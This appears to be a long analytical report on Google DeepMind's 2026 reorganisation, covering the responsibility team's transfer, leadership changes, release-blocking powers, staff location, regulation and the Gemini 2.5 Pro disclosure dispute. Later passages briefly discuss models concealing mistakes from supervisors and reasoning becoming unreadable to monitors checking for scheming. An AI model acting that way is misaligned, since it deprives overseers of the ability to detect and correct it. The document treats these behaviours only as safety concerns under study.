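In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into the company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity to make governance more central across its products. Google then broke the team up. About 90 percent of its members went to trust and safety, which was part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Jen Gennai, the team's founder and leader, left it suddenly. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects in the previous year, including the chatbot Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. Most of Google's teams did not have to consult it, so its influence depended on persuading them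 to ask for a review early.

This second change had happened by April 2024, when Pichai wrote in a reorganisation memo that Google had recently moved some responsibility teams to Trust and Safety and was spending more on testing AI there. He also wrote that the Responsible AI teams were moving from Google Research to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models.

The 2026 plan would move about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that had taken in the second group. It is not clear how many of them had come from Google Research two years earlier. But Pichai brought responsibility staff into the laboratory in 2024 for much the same reason that the staff wanted to stay there in 2026.

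### The objections

Reporter Erin Woo broke the story for the Journal, as Drecksler noted in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The Journal had seen discussions on a message board and the internal email announcing the move. The later summaries all draw on that report, so they do not independently confirm it.

Team members feared that their research would become less independent and that they would get worse at detecting threats. They also expected to know less about what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to choose the right research questions. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) lists cybersecurity threats in new models among the dangers staff thought they might miss. Some people asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but Google refused.

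The objection about Gemini's development seems the more serious one. If developers decided to train the next model on a large collection of laboratory protocols, a tester who heard about this in a weekly meeting could write new questions about laboratory technique before the model was finished. A tester in another division might ask last year's questions and miss the new skill, even if they received the finished model on time and nobody hid anything from them.

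The objection about independence is less straightforward, because the move could protect the testers from the heavy pressure on Google DeepMind to release Gemini quickly. Banks keep their risk officers separate from their traders for a similar reason, but a bank would not normally put its risk officers in the department that lobbies the government. If the team found that teenagers were becoming dependent on Gemini, the finding would be awkward for a colleague in global affairs who was trying to persuade a legislature that chatbots needed no new rules.

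The same conflict could arise over weapons. Google aims to warn governments about the most dangerous models, and having the testers in global affairs, which already deals with governments, might speed up those warnings. It might also give the policy staff more opportunity to soften a warning.

It is hard to judge how widely the team shared these fears, because nobody has reported how many of the 90 objected, and people who are content with a reorganisation seldom write about it on a message board. The requests for transfers are better evidence, because those employees were willing to change jobs over the move. Google could have refused the requests to silence a complaint, or to keep the team together. If the most worried researchers had stayed behind, global affairs might have been left with a team that could no longer run the tests.

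### Google's reply

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. In the statement that Blueprint for Free Speech reproduced, it said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and argued that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence on the safety of its models and products.

This has some merit. Trust and Safety was already testing AI in 2024, and its vice president, Laurie Richardson, wrote the foreword to Google's February 2026 report on responsible AI. According to that report, Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, whose specialists try to provoke harmful output, carried out more than 350 exercises in 2025, in areas such as child safety. Specialists in child safety and in biological weapons have different knowledge, but both have to find ways around a model's refusals, so they could share methods and software.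 If Trust and Safety is still part of global affairs, working in the same division would make that easier.

However, this argument is about how testers work with each other, while the staff were mainly worried about losing touch with developers. Helen King, the team's leader, reportedly addressed that worry more directly by assuring staff that the team would keep its remit, access, computing power and headcount, and that Google would still support publication of its research.

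If Google keeps to those terms, the team will be able to run the same tests on the same models. The terms would not replace what a tester learns by working in the same organisation as the developers. They also describe the team's position at the time of the move, and global affairs would presumably set later budgets. It could decide that a policy analyst would be more useful than a second virologist.

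Google's breakup of its Responsible Innovation team gives some idea of what to expect. Employees doubted that reviews against the AI principles would continue properly. Two years later, Google still said that experts, guided by those principles, reviewed its AI launches beforehand. The reviews had survived in some form, but outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer could still get a feature blocked, as happened with Imagen.

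CBRN testers may be in a stronger position than Responsible Innovation was. Most teams could ignore Responsible Innovation, whereas the Frontier Safety Framework requires weapons tests for new frontier models. The framework does not require this team to do the tests, though.

### Since the planned date

Neither Google nor any news organisation seems to have publicly confirmed that the team moved in early September as planned. It probably did, since Google had announced the change to staff and defended it in public beforehand.

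Google continued to test for these risks, and its October safety report for Gemini 4 Argon covered weapons. But Google had announced the model less than a month after the planned move, so much of the testing may have happened while the team was still in Google DeepMind. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon came later and would be better evidence if Google disclosed who tested them and how early the testers received them.

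Changes in what the team publishes may be easier to spot. If the team published a critical study of Gemini's effect on its users while part of global affairs, that would count against the fear that policy staff would suppress such work. A long period without such a study would be weaker evidence of suppression, because this kind of research can take years.

### The reporting line and the desks

The team lost its connection to London's management before the Journal's report appeared. Pichai and Hassabis announced that on 5 August Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was already in Mountain View. The September transfer Google planned would therefore take the testers out of a laboratory already run from California.

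If the transfer had come in July, it would have taken about 90 people out of Hassabis's organisation and, with them, much of London's authority over testing. By September, it did more to separate testers from developers than to separate London from California.

The published accounts of the move do not give a city for King, the head of global affairs or the team. Google's headquarters are in Mountain View, but the head of a lobbying division could just as well work in Washington. Nobody has reported that any staff changed offices, and a tester in London could get a new manager and division without relocating.

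Job notices give a rough idea of where this kind of work takes place:

| Job | Date | Offices | Part of the team that Google planned to move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Manager, Responsible Development and Innovation | Spring 2024 | London | Probably |
| Research engineer, CBRN | October 2025 | New York | Probably |
| Research engineer, Responsibility Engineering | May 2026 | London | Not known |
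| Research strategist, Emerging Impacts | June 2026 | Mountain View or New York | Not known |
| Principal virologist, Responsible Development and Innovation | July 2026 | Mountain View, Boulder, Cambridge (Massachusetts), Kirkland, New York or Washington | Probably |

Both CBRN jobs were in the United States, where the virologist could choose from six sites. Google was therefore recruiting in America for some of its most sensitive testing before the transfer. Two vacancies are too few to establish where most of the 90 people work, and the team may also include the London engineers who, according to Google DeepMind, build systems for tracking the safety of its models.

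In 2024 Google DeepMind placed its AGI Safety Manager in Responsible Development and Innovation, to run the AGI Safety Council's operations and write the analyses that inform its decisions. If the whole group moved, the people who write those analyses may now work in global affairs, while most of the researchers who best understand the risks of AGI remain in the laboratory. Google may equally have kept the manager's job in Google DeepMind, or ended it since 2024.

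### The safety teams that stayed

Google has not published a list of the teams that remained. Blueprint for Free Speech mentions only that research teams would stay. The vacancies that Google DeepMind advertised before the move are a reasonable guide, since there is no report of these groups leaving:

| Team | Work | Offices in notices |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment | Research on severe harms from advanced AI | London, San Francisco, Mountain View, New York |
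| Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Identifying and measuring catastrophic risks | London, San Francisco, New York |
| Frontier Safety Mitigations | Defences against dangerous misuse | London, San Francisco, Mountain View |
| Gemini Safety | Training Gemini to behave safely | London, Mountain View, Zurich, perhaps others |
| Safety Oversight | Engineering work on the safety of language models | London |

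Risk Assessment is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The evidence for Safety Oversight is Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Safety Oversight, DeepMind* (2026), a London job notice posted on 25 July.

Some of these teams overlap with the one that Google planned to move. In its job notice for Frontier Safety Mitigations, Google DeepMind lists CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation as critical areas, and the job includes designing new tests as well as defences. Gemini's developers would still have colleagues in their own organisation who could check whether an unfinished model would help with weapons, so the transfer is less dangerous than if all the CBRN specialists had left. The overlap could also weaken the responsibility team over time, because a developer in a hurry is likely to ask the closest testers.

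The psychological research has no equally obvious substitute. Specialists in manipulation could test whether Gemini can change someone's beliefs, but a lonely user may come to depend on a chatbot without being persuaded of anything.

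## The transfer of day-to-day control to California, and what London keeps

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu had already been in charge of Gemini's development for about a year, so the change probably made little difference to most engineers' work. It matters most when people disagree, because until August Hassabis could overrule Kavukcuoglu from London. Kavukcuoglu now answers to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

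### Kavukcuoglu's rise and his move to Mountain View

Kavukcuoglu was born in Turkey and took his doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. He then spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. By 2025 he was Google DeepMind's chief technology officer. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) gives a short biography.

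That summer Pichai also made Kavukcuoglu Google's Chief AI Architect, to build Gemini into products across the company. Four people told Reuters that some DeepMind leaders lost influence in the following months, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in shaping Gemini. Five said he had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026, according to Cai. If they are right, Hassabis remained chief executive for a year after he stopped making most of the decisions about Gemini.

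News organisations disagree about when Kavukcuoglu left London. The Financial Times put the move in 2025, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language summary, *谷歌AI重组* (2026). Bloomberg dated it to 2026 in a report republished by The Straits Times as *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google briefly overtook its competitors with Gemini 3 in November 2025. If Kavukcuoglu moved that year, he may have overseen the last stages of the model's development from California while the laboratory's chief executive was still in London.

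Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of Google's work on AI coding, also moved from Britain to California. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that having researchers on two continents had complicated decision-making and frustrated staff on both.

In Mountain View, Kavukcuoglu works beside Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, according to the Financial Times. Brin holds no executive title but helps test models and discusses their technical direction. At an event in June 2026, Brin said he would "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu and the team, but that Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver.

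One of Cai's sources said Brin had used his standing as co-founder to push resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human intervention. Google's Frontier Safety Framework recommends its strongest security for a model that can fully automate AI research. Google can pursue this ability and guard against it at the same time, but Brin has no published responsibility for the safeguards, and he sits closer to the head of Gemini than Hassabis does.

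### What passed to Kavukcuoglu and what Hassabis kept

Pichai and Hassabis each sent a note to Google DeepMind's staff on 5 August, and Google published both. Together they divide the work as follows:

| Responsibility | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Leading Google DeepMind, as senior vice president | Kavukcuoglu |
| Gemini model development | Kavukcuoglu |
| Frontier AI research | Kavukcuoglu |
| The Gemini app and developer teams | Kavukcuoglu |
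| Google's AI architecture, as Chief AI Architect | Kavukcuoglu, as before |
| Chair of Google DeepMind | Hassabis |
| Chief Scientist of Alphabet | Hassabis |
| Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company | Hassabis, as before |
| Advice to the laboratory's leaders on models and research | Hassabis |
| Strategic and global questions about AGI | Hassabis, with Pichai |
| Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release | Not assigned |

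Neither Pichai nor Hassabis said in his note who now makes safety decisions, and neither used the word "safety". Hassabis came closest when he told staff it was critical to get the next steps right so that AGI "goes well for humanity". Kavukcuoglu also sent a note, which Axios quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. He wrote that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, that his main concern was delivering the Gemini roadmap, and that the lab had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

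These omissions are weak evidence about Google's priorities. Executives seldom set out approval procedures in a note about promotions, and Google may have seen no reason to mention an arrangement that wasn't changing. Still, Pichai specified who would run the Gemini app but not who could stop the next Gemini.

Kavukcuoglu seems the most likely person to have the power to hold back a model. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu would lead Google DeepMind, and the head of a laboratory can normally hold back its products. But a governance body that the framework doesn't name must decide whether to accept the risk of the most dangerous models, and Kavukcuoglu could chair that body, be one of several members, or only receive its decisions.

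Hassabis's new title does not help much either. A company's chair usually leads its board, which can dismiss the chief executive. But Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and neither note mentions a board for Hassabis to lead. Unless there is a board that Google has not described, he cannot remove Kavukcuoglu himself and would have to persuade Pichai to do it.

Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Some employees saw this as a further loss of influence for a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. The title may matter less than they think, since a senior vice president who reports to Pichai can have all the powers Hassabis had. Kavukcuoglu may have more influence over the rest of Google, because he is also its Chief AI Architect and, according to a source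 quoted in the Axios article, handles the company's internal politics well.

### The reporting line of the safety organisation

Google has never published who Anca Dragan, the head of AI Safety and Alignment, reports to. Her organisation belongs to Google DeepMind, and nobody has reported that it left in August or September. Its reporting line therefore presumably runs through Kavukcuoglu to Pichai, instead of through Hassabis as it once did. The number of managers between Dragan and Kavukcuoglu is not public.

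That number could matter a lot. If Dragan reports directly to Kavukcuoglu, she can tell him herself that a model needs another two weeks of safety training. If she reports to whoever runs Gemini's post-training, her request first goes through a manager who would miss a deadline by granting it. That manager might pass it on accurately, or might soften "this isn't ready" to "the safety team would like more time".

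Pichai listed Gemini model development and frontier AI research as separate parts of Kavukcuoglu's job. Gemini Safety, which trains current models to behave safely, would fit into the first, and the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) into the second. Google could have split Dragan's organisation between two managers without telling anyone outside the company, although there is no sign that it did. 80,000 Hours introduced Rohin Shah in December 2025 as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, which confirms his role but does not show who he reports to.

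Daily work probably changed little for most safety researchers. On 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a meeting of the whole laboratory that day-to-day work would not change. They also said that several nontechnical teams would move into Google's corporate structure, two sources told Cai. About three weeks later, the press learned that the responsibility team would move to global affairs. It is unclear whether the two men already had that team in mind at the meeting, since its tests for biological and chemical weapons are technical work.

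### Two accounts of why Hassabis stepped back

Google presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" a role that would let Hassabis focus fully on the future of AGI. Hassabis said that AGI now seemed close and that he wanted time for the larger questions. A Google spokesperson denied that the change was related to Gemini's results, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarised the Guardian's report. Google also told Axios that Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day, was unconnected.

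Semafor's reporting largely supports this. Albergotti's two sources, who knew Hassabis's thinking, said he had spent at least a year considering leaving the post. They said nobody forced him out, but that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and would rather be a scientist with a vision. These details come from a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026). A Semafor editor who interviewed Hassabis in June also found him uninterested in discussing Google's AI products, even though some of them were doing well.

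Other news organisations described a loss of control. Reuters called the changes "a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy". Bloomberg reported that Google gathered its AI leaders in Mountain View to recover ground against Anthropic and OpenAI. The Financial Times spoke to more than ten current and former employees and reported that some executives were unhappy with how much effort Hassabis put into commercial work. One complaint was that Google had let people use AlphaFold, the protein-shape prediction program that won him a share of a Nobel Prize, for free and never earned back what it spent. According to 机器之心, people close to the company denied any obvious conflict.

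Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for about a year when Google first missed its date for Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026, so the delays to that model cannot have started Hassabis's withdrawal. But they could explain why Google made the arrangement official in August. By then, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had also left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic.

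A friend of Hassabis told the Financial Times that Hassabis was relieved and excited by the outcome, and listed not having to move to the United States among its advantages. This suggests that keeping the job might have required him to move. The remark is anonymous and reached 机器之心's readers in translation, so it is weak evidence. But it would reconcile the two accounts, that Hassabis preferred science to management and that Google wanted the manager of its AI in Mountain View.

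Hassabis's influence on safety now depends partly on which account is closer to the truth. If he left on good terms after a year of discussions with Pichai, Pichai will probably hear him out whenever he asks. If Pichai had lost confidence in him, he might take a warning from Hassabis about a dangerous model as another objection from someone who never cared enough about the business.

Even before August, Hassabis may not have been able to stop everything he disliked. Constantin writes that Hassabis demanded and won more control after Google's image generator embarrassed the company in 2024. Yet in April 2026, while he was still chief executive, Google made a deal that let the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it. Google's willingness to accept ethical limits had helped persuade him to sell DeepMind in 2014. No published account establishes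 whether he supported the Pentagon deal or opposed it and was overruled. According to InternetUA, Google maintains that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or control autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

### What London can still block

Google told Bloomberg that London remained an important hub for its AI talent and ambitions. Hassabis works there from Platform 37, the company's new offices. The offices are fair evidence that Google will keep employing many people in London, but they don't show what those people will be allowed to decide.

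London has also lost some senior staff. David Silver, one of its most distinguished researchers, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Simon Bouton, a 13-year veteran who oversaw operational staff, was planning to join the London company CuspAI, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, according to The Straits Times.

The positions that remain carry very different amounts of power over a release:

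| Position | Power to block a release | Other influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind | None published | Recommends to Kavukcuoglu and other leaders |
| Hassabis, Alphabet's chief scientist | None published | Recommends to Pichai |
| Shane Legg, Chief AGI Scientist | None published | Recommends |
| Legg, chair of the AGI Safety Council in April 2025 | Perhaps a power to delay under the 2025 rules; unclear now | Recommends safety measures |
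| Directors of the DeepMind Institute | None | Speak in public |
| Safety researchers in London | None published | Recommend through test results and advice |

The table's location for Legg is an assumption. He helped found DeepMind in London, but none of the reports on his recent work gives the city where he works.

As an adviser, Hassabis may have less information as well as less authority. Suppose that in 2027 testers find that a new Gemini model sometimes conceals its mistakes from the people supervising it, and they want to delay its release by a month. A chief executive would normally hear about this before approving the launch, but an adviser would hear only if someone thought to tell him. If Hassabis did hear, he could urge Kavukcuoglu to wait and, if that failed, call Pichai. He might well succeed, but he would need one of them to agree.

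Hassabis has one informal power, which is that he could do considerable damage to Google by resigning in protest or publicly calling a model unsafe, and Pichai must know this. The threat works best if he rarely makes it. It might stop a model that he thought could cause a catastrophe, but he could not use it to get two more weeks of testing for an ordinary release. He is also spending more time on Isomorphic Labs, which leaves less for following Gemini closely.

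Legg, who had chaired the AGI Safety Council and been ASAT's executive sponsor, seems to have kept his position through the reorganisation and is still Chief AGI Scientist. Google has not confirmed since August that he still leads the council, and the current framework no longer mentions the council. If the council kept its old powers, which it shared with two others, Legg's chairmanship is the closest thing to a written veto that any DeepMind founder has.

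In September, Legg told the Financial Times that AI was improving very fast and that its abilities must not get ahead of safety measures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed that companies slow their releases of frontier models without pausing development. Legg called this "worth considering" but thought companies would have to discuss carefully how to do it (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

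Google announced three Gemini 4 models in the following nine weeks. That doesn't show that anyone ignored Legg, because he had not proposed that Google slow down alone, and Google did hold the first model back from the public for 13 days. But readers could not have predicted Google's schedule from the interview, and the person who sets that schedule had promised velocity.

### The DeepMind Institute and its essay on safety

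Legg gave the interview as Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026. The institute publishes essays by people at Google and elsewhere about AGI and its effects on society, and aims to make academic research accessible to the public. Legg is its managing editor and directs it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. In their opening essay, the three wrote that society needs broad debate to reach a consensus on AGI, and that contributors "will not always agree", as Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*.

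The launch essay also listed cyberattacks and biological risks as present concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one. Google's safety framework covers all of these risks, so the directors and the people who test Gemini share many concerns. However, the institute has no published role in the testing, and it states that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

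The institute is also less of a London institution than its name suggests. Manyika belongs to Google's senior management, not to the old DeepMind, and the announcements do not say where the institute's staff work. One of its September essays, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), came from people at Google. It suggests that AGI may arrive as a society of cooperating AI agents with abilities that no single model has. If so, testing one model at a time could miss some of the danger, but the essay does not commit anyone at Google to testing differently.

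The DeepMind Institute's first essay on technical safety was *The case for reasoning transparency*, by Shah and Dragan. They argue that AI companies must keep models' written reasoning open to checks for scheming and deception, according to the summary on the institute's home page. A model can become harder to check if it does more of its reasoning without writing it out, or learns to write reasoning that looks harmless.

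They cited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning they thought had become worryingly less transparent. They argued that competition may weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. But they thought companies could keep building more capable models if developers designed in transparency from the start. This account of the essay comes from 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026).

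The essay is a poor test of the institute's independence because it criticises a competitor's model. An essay by the same two people about a decline in Gemini's transparency would be much stronger evidence that Google lets its safety researchers speak freely. The disclaimer also leaves Google free to act against the essay's advice. Google's lobbyists could oppose a law requiring readable reasoning while the essay recommending regulation stayed on the website.

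Like the alignment team's slides of early 2023, the essay does not commit Google to anything. But safety researchers now have a more prominent place to publish and more influence over the company's main product.

Shah and Dragan can do more about transparency through their jobs than through an essay. Suppose Gemini's developers could make the model a fifth cheaper to run by having it reason in internal numbers instead of words. ASAT could measure how much harder the new model was to monitor. Dragan's organisation could recommend keeping the old design or, as a compromise, having the new model write out its reasoning for the riskiest tasks. Kavukcuoglu, who oversees model development, could accept the recommendation or take the saving. Legg and Hassabis could advise him, and the institute could publish an essay about the choice.

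## Why the location of safety leaders matters

Location could affect Google's safety decisions in at least three ways. People who work near Gemini's developers may hear about problems sooner. Governments have more power over people and offices in their own territory. Employees in one country may also have rights, which those in another lack, that help them resist their managers. The evidence for these effects is mixed, and some of it has more to do with who manages a person than where they work.

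### Sitting beside Gemini's developers

Safety staff who sit near the developers can object to a plan before anyone has spent money on it. Suppose the people training the next Gemini decide to reward it for finishing tasks quickly, which might teach it to skip the written reasoning that monitors rely on. A safety researcher who hears this over lunch can suggest a different reward that afternoon. If the researcher only finds out from test results three months later, they have to ask the developers to repeat part of the training. A researcher in London is less likely to hear about a plan in California by chance, because London's working day ends as California's begins. Video calls don't solve this, since people usually schedule them to discuss problems they already know about.

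There is good evidence from another industry that this kind of contact matters. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studied software engineers at the headquarters of a large American online retailer. Some engineers had their whole team in one building, while others had teammates in a second building ten minutes' walk away or in other cities. When the pandemic closed the offices in 2020, everyone worked remotely. Any advantage the single-building teams had from sitting together should then have shrunk, while an advantage from another source, such as better managers, should have survived.

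Colleagues had to review each program before it went live, and the economists counted 174,014 review comments. While the offices were open, engineers on single-building teams received 1.92 more comments per program (23.9 percent) than those on teams split between the two buildings. When the offices closed, that gap shrank by 1.47 comments. Emanuel and colleagues conclude that sitting near teammates raised feedback by 18.3 percent, and the lost comments were disproportionately the useful ones. When the company later told staff to come in three days a week, engineers on single-building teams became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs than those on scattered teams.

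This supports putting safety staff near developers, but not necessarily moving a head of safety to California. The drop in comments came entirely from teammates, whom the economists define as people with the same manager. A Gemini developer and a member of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) probably have different managers, so the study gives little reason to think they would help each other more if they worked near each other. It better supports putting a safety specialist on the developers' own team.

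Location within California may also matter. At the retailer, a ten-minute walk between teammates reduced feedback as much as a separation of several states. ASAT has advertised many of its Californian jobs in San Francisco, well away from Mountain View. Someone there would share the developers' working hours, which is an advantage over London, but might otherwise gain very little. When a team at the retailer had even one distant member, the whole team moved its meetings online, and those who still sat together gave each other less feedback. Adding one Londoner to a team in Mountain View could therefore make the rest of that team work together less well.

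Comments on a retailer's code are very different from a warning about a dangerous model. The engineers were also 29 years old on average and had been at the company for 1.4 years, and the newest and youngest gained most from sitting together. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates because they spent more time helping. If safety research works the same way, moving ASAT's senior researchers next to Gemini's developers would improve the current model but leave them less time for research on later ones.

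The main objection to closeness is that it makes disagreement harder. A tester who has watched colleagues work every weekend towards a launch may hesitate to tell them to wait, or may come to see the risk as they do. This is plausible, but working in London doesn't necessarily make anyone independent. Google DeepMind staff there also depend on Google for pay and promotion, and their reporting line still ends with Sundar Pichai. The employees who objected to the responsibility team's transfer in August 2026 feared losing both access and independence, although Google had not asked anyone to relocate.

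### A proposal that reached both offices

Alex Turner, the ASAT researcher who worked on activation steering, tried to influence executives in both California and London in early 2026. He wanted to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body to enforce them. He seems to have lived in the San Francisco area, so he could go to Mountain View for lunch with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

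Turner then sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, who was still chief executive. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One referred Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked the idea but said an answer would take months. Turner offered to fly to London to answer questions but got no reply. Google signed the agreement in April.

Turner got a lunch because he was nearby, and distance may be why his other contact went unanswered. But neither contact changed the contract, and it is hard to see how being closer would have helped. Turner needed an executive who was willing to risk something over the issue and had enough influence to make Pichai change course. This account comes from Turner, who lost the argument, and he acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for their silence.

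Turner also disputes the idea, which he attributes to Hassabis, that a seat at the table protects ethical commitments better than a formal board. He argues that people with a seat face the same pressure as a board, and also have shares in the company, friendships with colleagues and a flattering view of themselves to protect. If Turner is right, Hassabis's distance from headquarters, living in London rather than California, did not offset those ties. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check.

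### What each government can require

Most of the new AI laws apply according to a company's size or where it sells its models, not where its safety staff work. The main ones outside Britain are those of New York, California and the EU. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the two states' rules, and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes the European Commission's powers.

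| Rules | Main duties or powers | What they follow |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's testing arrangements | None by law; companies choose whether to let the AI Security Institute test a model | The company's promises |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The company, except that the whistleblower rules probably follow the office |
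| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The company and its business in New York |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European market |
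| British employment law | Union access and recognition; protection for whistleblowers | The office |

The two American laws put their heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Google would exceed that threshold even if it had no safety researchers in either state. The European rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Neither London nor Mountain View is in the EU, so moving people between them does not change Google's duties in the EU.

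The possible fines also differ greatly. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024. If the Commission counted all of that as turnover, a 3 percent fine would be more than $10 billion, over ten thousand times New York's maximum for a first violation. A safety leader in London who wanted a legal argument for delaying a model would do better to cite the EU than the British government, even though Britain is no longer a member.

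SB 53's whistleblower protection is part of California's labour law and covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of a critical safety incident. A Gemini tester in Mountain View can presumably rely on it, while a colleague doing the same work in London would normally have to use British law. Moving from London to California would therefore change a tester's whistleblower protection.

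The best argument for keeping safety leaders in London is that Britain has so few binding rules on AI that officials rely on voluntary cooperation, which depends on trust and personal contacts. The AI Security Institute has its offices in London and recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. A safety leader in the same city may be able to arrange early access to models informally. If that person moved to Mountain View, the institute might lose that access, and no statute would replace it.

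A government can also press a company to be less careful, and this pressure doesn't depend on where the company's leaders work either. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Google had to worry about its own US government business whether Hassabis worked in London or Mountain View.

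### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's chief executive was still based in London when the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested Britain's voluntary system in 2025. On 25 March, Google made an experimental version free for anyone to use but published nothing about its safety tests, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental.

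Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had apparently broken promises made to the American government and at international summits. The most relevant were the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and other companies made for the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after releasing the model, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

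On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 members of both houses of Parliament. TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), they complained that the report was late, that the first model card contained no substantive detail about outside tests, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the AI Security Institute had taken part.

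Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company's models undergo rigorous checks by the AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception," but did not say when the checks took place. TIME found that Google had not given the institute access to the model before the release.

Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on how one reads it. The Seoul commitments set no deadline in days, so a report published three weeks after the model's release could still count as public reporting. But a safety report loses most of its purpose if it appears after anyone can use the model. Calling the release experimental does little to justify the delay, because an attacker can get the same help from an experimental model as from a finished one.

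The London headquarters gave the parliamentarians some leverage. Campaigners targeted Google, although some rivals disclosed less, partly because Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer with its headquarters in Britain. PauseAI's supporters emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. MPs can also demand testimony or documents more easily from a safety leader who lives in London than from one who lives in Berkeley. In 2018 a House of Commons committee repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg to appear, but he stayed in California. When the founder of a small American software company visited London that November, the same committee made him hand over internal Facebook documents.

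Still, the letter could not compel Google to answer, and Google conceded nothing in its public reply. The institute had apparently not received early access even though both organisations were in London. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that closeness makes a voluntary system work, though it is a single case and Google may have given the institute earlier access to other models.

Google's habits seem to have improved afterwards. In October 2026 it dated Gemini 4 Argon's model card to the day of the general release. The parliamentarians may deserve some credit, but by then California's SB 53 required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than the day they deployed it. Large developers must also explain how far outside evaluators took part. The British letter had asked for roughly the same things, but California made them compulsory. Google could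 still try to argue that the rule doesn't cover an experimental release, since SB 53 makes an exception for access given mainly to evaluate a model.

### London's staff and the Pentagon agreement

British employment law gives Google DeepMind's London staff a way to organise that their Californian colleagues lack, and the London staff have started to use it. Their campaign is mostly about military contracts, but it is also relevant to safety because the organisers want a say in how Google develops and deploys AI.

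The campaign began after February 2025, when Google dropped a pledge in its AI principles not to build weapons or certain kinds of surveillance technology. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. In April 2026, shortly before the Pentagon agreement, more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to reject it. In their letter, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, they argued that Google could guarantee against extremely harmful uses only by refusing all classified work.

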